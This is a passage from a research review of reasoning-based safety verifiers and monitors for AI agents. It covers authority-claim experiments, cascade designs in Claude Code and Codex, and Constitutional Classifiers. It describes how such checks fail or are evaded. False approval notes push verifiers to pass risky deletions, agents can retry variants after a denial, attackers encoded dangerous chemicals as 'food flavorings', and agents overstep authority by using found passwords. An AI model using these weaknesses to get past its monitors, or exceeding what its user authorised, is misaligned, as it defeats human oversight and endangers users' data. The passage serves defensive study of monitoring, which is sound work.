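Reasoning helped mostly on hard items. It raised the trained Nemotron guard's F1 from 21.8 to 44.9 on hard policies but changed its scores little on easy ones. However, Kazemi Rad and colleagues used language models to generate the policies and labels, so results might differ on a real company's policies. They classed a policy as hard when three models tended to disagree about the verdict.

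Chegini and colleagues tested models without this kind of training. Asking one of them, Llama 3 8B, to reason lowered its recall by 17 percentage points, so the request must have changed its verdict on at least 17% of unsafe items.

### Why some scores move and others stay flat

Chegini and colleagues stopped models partway through their reasoning and read the scores, using a version of the 2023 test in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short. Unlike Na's probe readings, these scores changed sharply, in one case from 9% to 99%. The item stayed the same throughout, so the model's written reasoning must have changed the score.

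Training probably does not explain the difference from Na's result, although a guard trained on matching reasons and verdicts might settle on its verdict earlier. The 9% to 99% case came from an ordinary Llama model prompted to reason, but the average score also climbed in the copy of Llama that Chegini and colleagues had trained on GuardReasoner's data, which Na also used.

Model size may matter. The rising averages come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, while the guards in Na's comparisons had one to three billion. A larger model might write reasoning more worth following, but neither study tests this.

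The choice of examples probably explains more. The climbing averages cover only safe items that a model wrongly blocked. For the trained guard, those are about 1,300 of roughly 14,000 items, or 9%. Its score could swing widely on those items and stay steady on the rest, so few verdicts would change overall. A score can also climb from 60% to 99% without changing the verdict.

The two studies also measure different things. Chegini and colleagues record the verdict the model would give if it stopped reasoning at that point, while Na's probe tests for a pattern in the internal state. Either measure could change without the other, even in the same guard. Researchers could settle the matter by taking both measurements on one guard, using a random sample of items that includes right and wrong verdicts.

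### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

Sometimes a guard writes that a request is harmful and then returns "safe", so its stated reasons cannot have determined the verdict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) call this under-enforcement in *ConsisGuard*. They call it over-enforcement when the guard reasons that an item is acceptable but blocks it anyway. They found both in a guard trained in the ordinary way to write reasons before its verdict. Islam and colleagues found similar mismatches in ARBITER.

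How often a model's answer departs from its reasoning may depend heavily on the task. *BEAVER* (2025) tested two models with built-in reasoning that were answering requests, not judging them. When their reasoning decided to refuse a request for toxic text, the answer was still risky in only 5.8% and 3.0% of cases. On programming tasks, when the models drafted secure code in their reasoning, they then gave an answer with a high risk of being insecure 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

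To reduce such mismatches in guards, Wang and colleagues score each explanation in two ways. One score, $S_{\text{pg}}$, measures whether the reasoning applies the safety policy properly, and the other, $S_{\text{de}}$, measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. They combine the two into a consistency score, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$S_{\text{pec}} = \lambda S_{\text{pg}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{de}}.$$

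A larger model writes reasoning for labelled examples, and the researchers train the guard only on examples with a high consistency score. They next identify the parts of the guard most involved in writing reasons and in giving verdicts. They then train the guard further to keep the activity of those parts close to its pattern in the most consistent examples.

The table shows results on users' prompts for a guard with three billion parameters.

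| Version | Consistency score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.45 | 56.9 |
| Without the filtered reasoning | 8.53 | 74.1 |
| Without the internal alignment | 8.20 | 80.6 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 8.86 | 81.0 |

The full version is both the most consistent and the most accurate, but higher consistency does not always come with higher accuracy. The version without the filtered reasoning is more consistent than the one without the internal alignment, yet its F1 is 6.5 points lower. At seven billion parameters, a guard trained by a standard preference method scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 to 9.36) but slightly lower on F1.

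Other language models assign the consistency scores, and they may score reasoning too highly when it merely sounds convincing. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect security analyses as incorrect.

A high consistency score also doesn't show that the reasoning produced the verdict. A guard that reaches its verdict first and then writes reasons to match would score just as well. Training for consistency could even make post-hoc explanations harder to detect by removing the contradictions that reveal some of them.

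A more direct test is to change the reasoning so that it supports the opposite verdict, then check whether the verifier's verdict changes too. If the verifier on the server has written that no second copy of the backups exists, a tester could edit the sentence to say that one does, without changing the command or the backup record. If the verifier still blocks the deletion, that sentence did not determine its verdict. If it approves the deletion, its verdict depends on the written reasoning, even when the record contradicts it.

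## What claims of authority do to a verifier's decision

Suppose the verifier receives the command to delete "old-backups" with a note saying that the operations team has approved the deletion. If the team did approve it, the verifier should probably let the command run, since the team is entitled to delete its own files. If nobody approved it, the command may destroy data the company needs.

The note is an authority claim, a statement in the material under review that someone has approved the action. Its verification status is the record of whether anyone has checked it. Deferring to authority is often correct. Refunding a customer or giving a contractor access to a database is right only if the proper person agreed to it. Reading the note more carefully doesn't show whether they did, because a false note can use the same words as a true one.

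Other signals have the same weakness. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested safeguards that look for signs that outside text, rather than the user, caused an agent to use a tool. But outside text can also influence actions that the user authorised. When the researchers set the threshold so that the safeguard flagged no harmless authorised action, it missed 75% of the unauthorised actions with a Llama model and 62.5% with a Gemma model.

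How much a claim should count depends on how often it accompanies authorised and unauthorised actions. If $A$ means that someone authorised the action and $C$ that a claim accompanies it, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(\text{not } A \mid C)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(C \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

Suppose half the deletions that reach the verifier are authorised, and a note accompanies 90% of those and 10% of the unauthorised ones. A deletion with a note is authorised 90% of the time. If agents instead attach the note to 80% of the unauthorised deletions, that figure falls to 53%, and the note is almost worthless. A verifier that sees one command at a time can't tell which situation it is in.

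### Noticing a hazard and blocking it

The verifier on the server has to judge whether the deletion could do harm and whether someone with the right to accept that harm has done so. Asking for an explanation may improve only the first judgment. The verifier might write that the folder holds the only known backups, add that the operations team has approved the deletion, and let the command run. The agent in Sidot's study did much the same when it named the hazard and then cited the claim of authority as grounds to approve.

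A verifier may mention a hazard in its explanation but still allow the action because someone claims it was approved. That explanation can be faithful, since the claim may really have produced the verdict. It can also look sound to an auditor, who has no more evidence of the claimed approval than the verifier had. A tester who counts how many explanations mention the hazard will therefore overestimate how many unsafe actions the verifier stops.

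### The same claim with and without its label

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when a verifier receives an authority claim without being told whether the claim was verified. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that are acceptable only with verified authorisation, such as approving an invoice that has no matching purchase order or merging code with one approval instead of the required two. Another 16 were routine actions that a verifier should approve anyway, such as restarting a test server that returns errors.

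Each action appeared in four versions. The first made no claim of authority. The second said that another agent had claimed authorisation, and labelled that claim unverified. The third stated the authorisation as fact, with no label, and the fourth labelled it verified.

Nine of the eleven verifiers were open-weight models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Hu read their probability of approving from the verdict token, without any written reasoning. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, ran on their providers' servers. They judged each item five times, reasoning step by step each time, and Hu counted the approvals. The table gives the average approval across the 40 risky actions.

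| Verifier | No claim | Labelled unverified | Bare claim | Labelled verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
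| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4% | 64.8% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

Removing the "unverified" label raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Approval rose by more than chance would explain in seven of the nine open-weight verifiers. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, approved almost everything even with the label, so their approval rates had little room to rise.

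These rises combine the effect of the claim itself with the loss of the caution that the label had produced. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the risky actions when nobody claimed authorisation, and the bare claim raised that rate by only 22 points, so most of the model's 89-point rise came from losing that caution. For Llama, the bare claim raised the corresponding rate by 36 points.

In seven of the eleven verifiers, a claim of authorisation raised approval even when it was labelled as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B's approval rate rose from 4% to 99%. These models apparently responded to the mention of authorisation largely regardless of the label.

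All the verifiers treated a bare claim of authority much like a verified one. If the actions labelled "verified" really were authorised and the others were not, Llama's d′ for telling them apart is about 1.9 when the unauthorised actions are labelled "unverified" and about 0.02 when they carry a bare claim. Llama therefore relied almost entirely on the "unverified" label to separate them. But the "verified" label is only text, so whoever writes a false claim can also write a false label.

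The label also cost some legitimate work. With it, Llama's approval of the 16 safe actions dropped from 70% to 40%.

Hu's bare claim omitted both the label and the name of the agent making the claim, so either omission could have raised approval. In a further test, three verifiers saw the same claim with different labels. "Unconfirmed" lowered approval roughly as much as "unverified", but a label stating only that the requester had reported the authorisation lowered it less. With that wording, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% for "unverified". An explicit warning reduced approval to zero in all three verifiers, but the test included only risky actions, and the warning might have stopped legitimate ones too.

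### How agents lose the label

A label can disappear without an attack on the system. For example, one agent may propose an action, a second may summarise the proposal, and a third may store a shortened version that the verifier reads later. Hu therefore treats this mainly as a reliability failure.

To measure how often this happens, Hu collected 60 summaries from five models and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judge whether each still made clear that the authorisation was unverified. Between 10% and 13% of the summaries lost that information completely. Shortening notes for storage removed it much more often, in 36% to 90% of notes across five models with 50 notes each.

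Hu then ran a complete chain with a small summariser, a model that compresses notes for storage, and a separate verifier.

| Verifier | Risky actions approved, label intact → after the chain | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% → 81% | 57% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% → 67% | 47% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% → 57% | 100% → 0% |

Qwen2.5-14B approved no risky actions while the label was intact, but only because it blocked everything.

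The models still approved many risky actions when summaries kept the label's wording. A better summariser kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but Qwen2.5-7B still approved 48% of the risky actions, down from 58%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 43%, down from 53%. With only 40 risky actions, either drop could be due to chance. Hu noticed that these summaries often stated the authorisation first and left the caveat to the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

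Adding a label back at the end of a note restored only part of the verifiers' caution. On the 15 notes per verifier that had lost their verification status, the label cut the approval rate by 15 to 27 percentage points, to between 41% and 69%. Hu concludes that agents should attach the verification status to the claim as data instead of stating it only in the prose.

The position of the claim also matters. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) moved an authority's wrong claim from the start of a prompt to the end without changing its words. All five models tested deferred to it more often, by up to 9.9 percentage points. They also deferred more when several authorities agreed.

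### Does a claim move the threshold or reduce discrimination?

Hu repeated the experiment on material by other researchers. The tests used 754 harmful and 971 benign prompts from WildGuard, and 250 unsafe and 250 safe tool requests from ATBench, a benchmark for agents. The panel was the same nine open-weight models, except that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 replaced the smallest. In these tests, the unlabelled claim was still that a supervisor had reported the authorisation.

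The claim of authority raised the nine verifiers' average approval rate from 0.156 to 0.298 for harmful WildGuard prompts and from 0.530 to 0.735 for unsafe ATBench requests. Averages calculated from Hu's results show that approval of acceptable items also rose, from 0.506 to 0.732 for WildGuard's benign prompts and from 0.716 to 0.863 for ATBench's safe requests.

Qwen2.5-32B on WildGuard shows what this does to d′. The claim raised its approval of harmful prompts from 0.122 to 0.267 and of benign prompts from 0.586 to 0.809. Recall is one minus the first figure and the false-positive rate is one minus the second, so

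$$d'_{\text{no claim}} \approx z(0.878) - z(0.414) = 1.38,$$

$$d'_{\text{claim}} \approx z(0.733) - z(0.191) = 1.50.$$

The claim of authority mainly raised the verifier's threshold for blocking, with the criterion c rising from −0.47 to 0.13. The verifier still separated harmful from benign prompts about as well as before.

These values are approximate because Hu reports average probabilities of approval instead of counts of verdicts. An average of 0.267 could mean that the verifier is almost certain to approve 27% of the harmful prompts, or that it gives every harmful prompt a 27% chance of approval. If the operator blocks whenever "refuse" is the more likely token, the verifier would let through 27% of the harmful prompts in the first case and none in the second.

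By the same calculation, the claim raised d′ for all nine verifiers on WildGuard, by less than 0.3 for eight of them. On ATBench, d′ rose for four and fell for five. Gemma-2-9B is a clear exception to the threshold explanation. The claim raised its approval of unsafe requests from 33% to 95% and of safe ones from 64% to 96%, which lowered its d′ from about 0.80 to 0.10.

A shift in threshold can make a verifier much worse at separating harmful from benign prompts, even if d′ is the same with and without claims of authority, because the shift applies only to items that carry a claim. Suppose every harmful prompt sent to Qwen2.5-32B came with a claim and no benign prompt did. The verifier would approve 26.7% of the harmful prompts and 58.6% of the benign ones, and its d′ across the whole set would be about 0.84 instead of 1.38. Anyone who wants an unsafe output to pass can add a claim in one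 sentence. The operator can't correct for this with a single new threshold, since one strict enough for items with claims would block more of the safe items without them.

### Does it matter who makes the claim?

Researchers had studied deference to authority in language models before anyone measured it in verifiers. *BiasScope* (2026) defines authority bias in a model acting as a judge as relying too much on prestigious sources or phrases that suggest expert backing, while disregarding the logic and accuracy of the content. Authority bias is closely related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people even when doing so makes its answers less accurate.

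In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added one line in which a person of a certain rank endorsed a particular answer. On medical exam questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion parameters scored 54% without any endorsement. It scored 52% when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and 19% when a board-certified physician did. The physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more confident in its answers. When the physician endorsed the right answer, the score rose to 92%.

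Researchers disagree about whether a speaker's rank matters. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) concludes that models respond to the opinion itself and that the speaker's claimed expertise makes little difference. It also found that models agree more with opinions stated in the first person ("I believe") than in the third. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) reply that the earlier study described speakers by skill level instead of recognised position, and often had them answer on unrelated subjects, such as a novice in statistics answering about quantum computing.

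Claims of authority in agents' notes usually cite a position, such as a supervisor or an operations team, which is closer to Joswin and colleagues' design. However, the claim in Hu's 40 risky actions named nobody and still raised approval in all eleven verifiers. Citing a high rank may strengthen the effect but apparently isn't necessary for it.

### Whether reasoning protects the verifier

In Hu's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini wrote out their reasoning before every verdict. When given a bare claim of authority, they approved the risky actions 98.5% and 99.5% of the time, respectively. Reasoning did not stop them from deferring, but Hu did not test these two models without it, so the results don't show whether it made them more or less likely to defer.

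Hu compared verifiers with and without reasoning on the same models in a smaller test, using 120 harmful WildGuard prompts and three open-weight models. The test measured how much adding a "verified" label to a claim raised approval. For Mistral-7B, the label raised approval by 8.3 percentage points without reasoning and 6.8 with it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rise was 1.7 points without reasoning and 4.2 with it. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no rise either way. Hu used this test to check that the two ways of measuring approval agreed. It had no version without a claim, so it can't show whether reasoning reduces the effect of adding one. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same verifier on the same items with and without a claim, both with and without reasoning, and compare how much the claim raised approval in each case.

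Writing out its reasoning probably gives a verifier little protection against false claims of authority. Written working can expose a wrong answer to 47 times 68, but it can't reveal whether the operations team approved a deletion. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) distinguishes reasoning more from checking, and asks whether reasoning reduces deference specifically where it lets a model verify the claim. Reasoning could still help if the verifier notices that nobody has checked the approval and treats the missing check as a reason to block.

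Studies of other tasks give mixed results. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy but can also hide it behind a convincing argument. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models with built-in reasoning as judges, adding statements that lent false authority to wrong answers. The models' accuracy stayed fairly stable when they judged which reply people would prefer, but they were more susceptible to false authority on factual questions. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 abandoned a correct initial judgment after reading a false statement with a citation. These models date from early 2025 or before.

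Mammen and colleagues report that reasoning models were about as susceptible to endorsements as other models. But they read each answer from the model's output probabilities, without letting it write anything first. Their result therefore concerns models trained to reason, and is little evidence of what happens when a verifier explains itself.

Joswin and colleagues found that a physician's wrong hint cut the accuracy of three small models to between 15% and 34% when the models answered directly. They then collected examples in which the models reasoned step by step and still chose the hinted answer. In one, Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that a diabetic patient's urine would contain little bicarbonate, then chose an option that listed it as high. In another, Qwen3-8B correctly linked a newborn's caramel-like smell to one metabolic disease before the hint, but after it attributed the smell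 to a different disease whose treatment matched the physician's answer.

An auditor could catch Gemma's failure by checking for consistency, because its answer contradicts its reasoning. Qwen's answer follows from its argument, so only someone who knows the medicine would notice the false step. Joswin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and give no rates, so it is unknown how often reasoning prevented a wrong answer.

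They also argue that the physician's hint erases the right answer from the model's internal state. A probe they trained on runs without hints identified the right answer more than 90% of the time in Gemma, but only about 5% of the time once the hint had changed Gemma's choice. However, without the hint, the right answer to those questions was also the one Gemma was about to give, so the probe may have detected only the upcoming answer. In that case, Gemma could still hold the right answer in a form the probe doesn't detect.

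### Telling the verifier to distrust claims

One remedy is to tell the verifier that authorisation counts only if someone has verified it. Hu added this rule to six open-weight verifiers' instructions and repeated the test on the 40 risky actions. The rule removed the difference between the bare claim and the claim labelled as unverified for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but increased it for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many safe actions even when the authorisation was labelled as verified in the note. An operator would have to test the rule on the verifier they plan to use, and include legitimate actions in the test.

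Asking a model to point out attempts to influence it can also make it more susceptible to them. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models from several developers in December 2025 on multiple-choice questions with hints that all pointed to wrong answers. One experiment with 660 trials compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with an instruction to look for hints, report them and state whether to follow them. Models chose the hinted answer in 29.5% of trials with ordinary reasoning and 53.2% with the instruction, and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%.

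Mehta suggests that discussing a hint makes it more prominent. The instruction also presented following the hint as acceptable, which may have contributed. With about 220 trials in each condition, the rise is much larger than chance would produce, but the conditions did not use the same questions, so differences in difficulty could explain some of it. The models also weren't judging anyone else's output. Still, an instruction to "list any approvals you find" could affect a verifier in the same way, by turning a passing remark into a stated reason to approve.

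How often models followed a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. In a separate test with ordinary reasoning, they most often followed the opinion of a user who was supposedly right most of the time, doing so in 45.5% of cases. They followed a hint credited to a textbook in 40.9% of cases, one credited to an expert in 14.5%, and a message that looked like confirmation from the system in only 8.2%.

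Mehta also found that models told to look for hints reported hints in 68.2% of 220 questions that contained none. This figure is probably too high, because the software that detected reports searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted a reply saying there was no hint.

In the main experiment, models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of the trials with ordinary reasoning, where they weren't instructed to report it. Over all 5,788 trials, models chose the hinted answer 1,281 times, and in 382 of those cases (30%) they hadn't mentioned the hint. Excluding the third of the trials in which the instruction made them report it would raise that share. If verifiers behave similarly, an auditor can't rule out that an authority claim affected the verdict just because the explanation doesn't mention it.

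An agent that is unsure about an approval can ask the person it works for. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted that person before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The runs with a consultation may have differed in other ways, so asking might not explain the whole difference. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious instructions planted in their material, so a verifier that only looks for attacks would miss many of these cases.

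## Running explained checks alongside other verifiers

An operator can combine a verifier that explains its checks with a faster one that doesn't. The main options are to average their scores, to have the explaining verifier review only outputs the faster one flags, or to let either one block an output.

### Averaging scores with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues tried averaging the score a model gives with reasoning off and the one it gives with reasoning on:

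$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{off}} + s_{\text{on}}\right).$$

Averaging the scores a verifier gives with and without reasoning can spread out scores that reasoning pushes to the extremes. Suppose two outputs both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.3 and 0.8 without it. Their averages are about 0.65 and 0.90, so a threshold can separate them. The outputs with the highest averages are those that look suspicious both with and without reasoning.

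On CovidQA, averaging the two modes gave QwQ-32B 79.2% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 70.6% with reasoning on and 26.6% with it off. The average also matched or beat the better mode on the other hallucination detection sets. But Chegini and colleagues tested averaging only for detecting unsupported answers, not unsafe content. Reasoning lowered recall at the same false-positive rate on most of the safety sets, so averaging might do no better there than leaving reasoning off.

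The method of averaging matters too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system at Anthropic that averages log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of probabilities. It combines a probe on the chatbot's internal state with a separate guard:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}.$$

The paper describes no written reasoning in either one. With a reasoning guard, averaging log-odds could cause trouble because it gives extreme scores more influence. If an output scores 0.999 with reasoning and 0.3 without, averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, while averaging the log-odds with equal weights gives 0.95. The score with reasoning would then nearly always determine the result, even when it was wrong.

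### A fast guard that selects what to review

In a cascade, a fast guard screens every output and a reasoning guard reviews only those the fast guard flags. The system blocks an output only if both classify it as unsafe. Suppose 10,000 outputs include 100 unsafe ones. The fast guard flags 95% of the unsafe outputs and 10% of the safe ones. The reasoning guard then upholds 80% of the flags on unsafe outputs and 10% of the flags on safe ones.

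| | Unsafe outputs | Safe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged by the fast guard | 95 | 990 |
| Blocked after review | 76 | 99 |

The reasoning guard reviews 1,085 outputs instead of 10,000. It removes 90% of the false alarms but also releases 19 unsafe outputs that the fast guard had flagged.

It can't recover the five unsafe outputs that the fast guard passed, because it never receives them. If $r_1$ is the fast guard's recall and $r_2$ is the share of flagged unsafe outputs that the reasoning guard upholds, the recall of the cascade is

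$$r = r_1 r_2 \le r_1.$$

Even a perfect reasoning guard would stop only 95 of the 100 unsafe outputs. An operator can raise that limit by lowering the fast guard's threshold, but the reasoning guard would then have many more outputs to review. If the fast guard flagged 99% of unsafe outputs and 30% of safe ones, and the reasoning guard upheld the same shares as before, the cascade would catch about 79 unsafe outputs, but it would need 3,069 reviews and wrongly block 297 safe outputs.

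The operator should also compare the cascade with the fast guard alone at a stricter threshold. If the fast guard's scores for safe and unsafe outputs follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 73 unsafe outputs in this example at the cascade's false-positive rate of 1%. Adding the reasoning guard would then catch only about three more.

The 80% and 10% apply to items that the fast guard has flagged. These include the safe outputs that look most dangerous, so the reasoning guard may raise more false alarms on them than on ordinary safe outputs. A tester therefore has to measure the reasoning guard on flagged items.

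### The cascade in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade that checks actions by its programming agent, Claude Code. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, run without a model checking them. For the rest, a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, outputs a single yes-or-no token. If it flags an action, the same model processes the same material again and reasons before deciding.

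| | Safe actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test actions | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. Based on these rates, the reasoning stage upheld about 5% of the flags on safe actions, 89% on overeager actions and 96% on data leaks.

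A stricter fast filter would probably have done worse than the cascade. By the same bell-curve calculation, a filter strict enough to block 0.4% of safe actions would have caught about 59% of the overeager actions and 79% of the data leaks, compared with 83% and 94% for the cascade. The calculation would underestimate how much the filter would catch if dangerous actions vary more than safe ones in how suspicious they look.

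These figures are some of the better evidence that a reasoned check can help when false alarms must be rare, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasoning. The instruction also changed between stages, from erring towards blocking to judging carefully, and Anthropic gives no results for a second stage that judged carefully without writing out its reasoning. The test included only 52 real overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

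In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the deployed verifier, which reasons before giving its verdict, recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the verifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version that did more good than harm.

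### What the verifier receives

Anthropic gives the verifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue that the user has already approved something. It also removes the results of earlier commands, since a web page or file might contain planted instructions. If someone had written in a file that the operations team had approved deleting "old-backups", the verifier would not receive that note.

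Removing that text also removes evidence. If the agent had listed the server's backups and found a second copy, the verifier would not see the list, because it is the result of a command. Anthropic accepts this loss, and reports that including the agent's messages and command results made the verifier worse at detecting overeager actions. The verifier missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

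A verifier can also miss unauthorised actions when one agent delegates a task to another. The first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the second agent does appears authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the task at delegation, when the verifier can still compare it with what the user wrote.

Later changes gave the verifier back some evidence that the agent doesn't write. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the verifier now receives the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and is told whether code is going to a public or private location. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system before and after a round of such changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These were synthetic attacks designed to find weaknesses, so neither rate applies to ordinary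 use.

Tests of a whole system can hide how much its verifier contributes. In a separate evaluation with planted instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of Anthropic's models running in auto mode. But without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance.

### Rules and classifiers that decide when reasoning runs

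OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed rule under which a separate reasoning model reviews an action only when Codex asks to go outside the sandbox.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. In tests, it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. The 0.9% it denied is only a rough estimate of its false alarm rate, because OpenAI compared its decisions with users' approvals, and users also approve some dangerous actions.

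The limit on a cascade's recall applies here too. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation adds that the reviewer has nothing to check if the user has set Codex never to ask for approval.

Both companies send the reason for a denial back to the agent. At OpenAI, Codex then found an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases. An explanation can therefore be useful even if it doesn't affect the verdict, because a denial alone gives the agent little idea of what to change.

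The verifier's reason for blocking an action might also help an agent find a version that will pass. If three versions of a dangerous command each had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 43%. The real chance is probably lower, because a verifier that blocks one version is likely to block a similar one. Anthropic stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI also stops it after repeated denials.

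OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company checks chatbot content in areas such as biology and self-harm. Small classifiers with high recall pick out relevant content, and an internal reasoning model called Safety Reasoner compares it with a written policy. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs asynchronously so that the user doesn't have to wait, but OpenAI may then have to intervene after the user has read part of the reply.

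OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons from the policy. A larger reasoning model is not necessarily better. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the version with 120 billion parameters had an F1 of 79.3 on ToxicChat, and the version with 20 billion had 79.9.

Some harm is spread over many conversations, each of which looks harmless. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, in addition to the checks that block individual replies.

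### What a cascade costs

If $c_1$ is the cost of a fast check, $c_2$ the cost of a slower review and $p$ the share of items that the fast guard passes on, the average cost per item is

$$c = c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

ARBITER takes 0.66 seconds per check with reasoning and 0.07 without. At those speeds, the illustrative cascade would take about 12 minutes for 10,000 fast checks and another 12 for 1,085 reasoned reviews. Reasoning about all 10,000 outputs would take 110 minutes, and running both checks on every output to average them would take about 122.

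Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how far this can reduce the computation needed to guard a chatbot. These classifiers are trained on examples generated from written rules, here about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table gives results for four successive designs. Computation is relative to the oldest design, and the last column gives the number of serious weaknesses that hired attackers found.

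| Design | Computation | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One guard reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and guard combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A single guard replaced the separate ones because attackers had gotten the chatbot to reply in code. It called dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which a guard reading only the reply could not interpret. This guard needs the whole exchange to interpret the reply, whereas in Claude Code, Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the verifier because the agent might use it to persuade the verifier.

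The formula accounts for the last drop in compute. In the third design, the small guard uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a check by the larger guard. The probe uses almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed, and it passes on 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the average to 0.055, about one-eighth as much, which matches the drop from 27.8 to 3.5. The earlier drop from 150 to 27.8 came partly from newer models and faster software.

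Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot, compared with 23.7% for the company's first published version. Safety Reasoner has used up to 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's launches. The two systems cover different harms, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap. The counts of weaknesses are too small to rank the last three designs by security.

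Claude Code's verifier also saves money by using the same prompt for both stages, except for the final instruction. This lets the reasoning stage reuse most of the computation from the fast filter, though it still has to generate the reasoning.

### When any verifier can block

A cascade blocks an output only when both verifiers flag it. An operator who worries more about missing unsafe outputs can run both verifiers on every output and block any that either one flags.

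Sidot's agent blocked 44% of unsafe runs when it had to state its checks, so it missed 56%. Two verifiers with that miss rate would both miss 0.56 × 0.56 = 31% of unsafe outputs if their errors were independent. If they always missed the same outputs, they would still miss 56%, and the second verifier would add nothing. In between, for a miss rate $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the misses,

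$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

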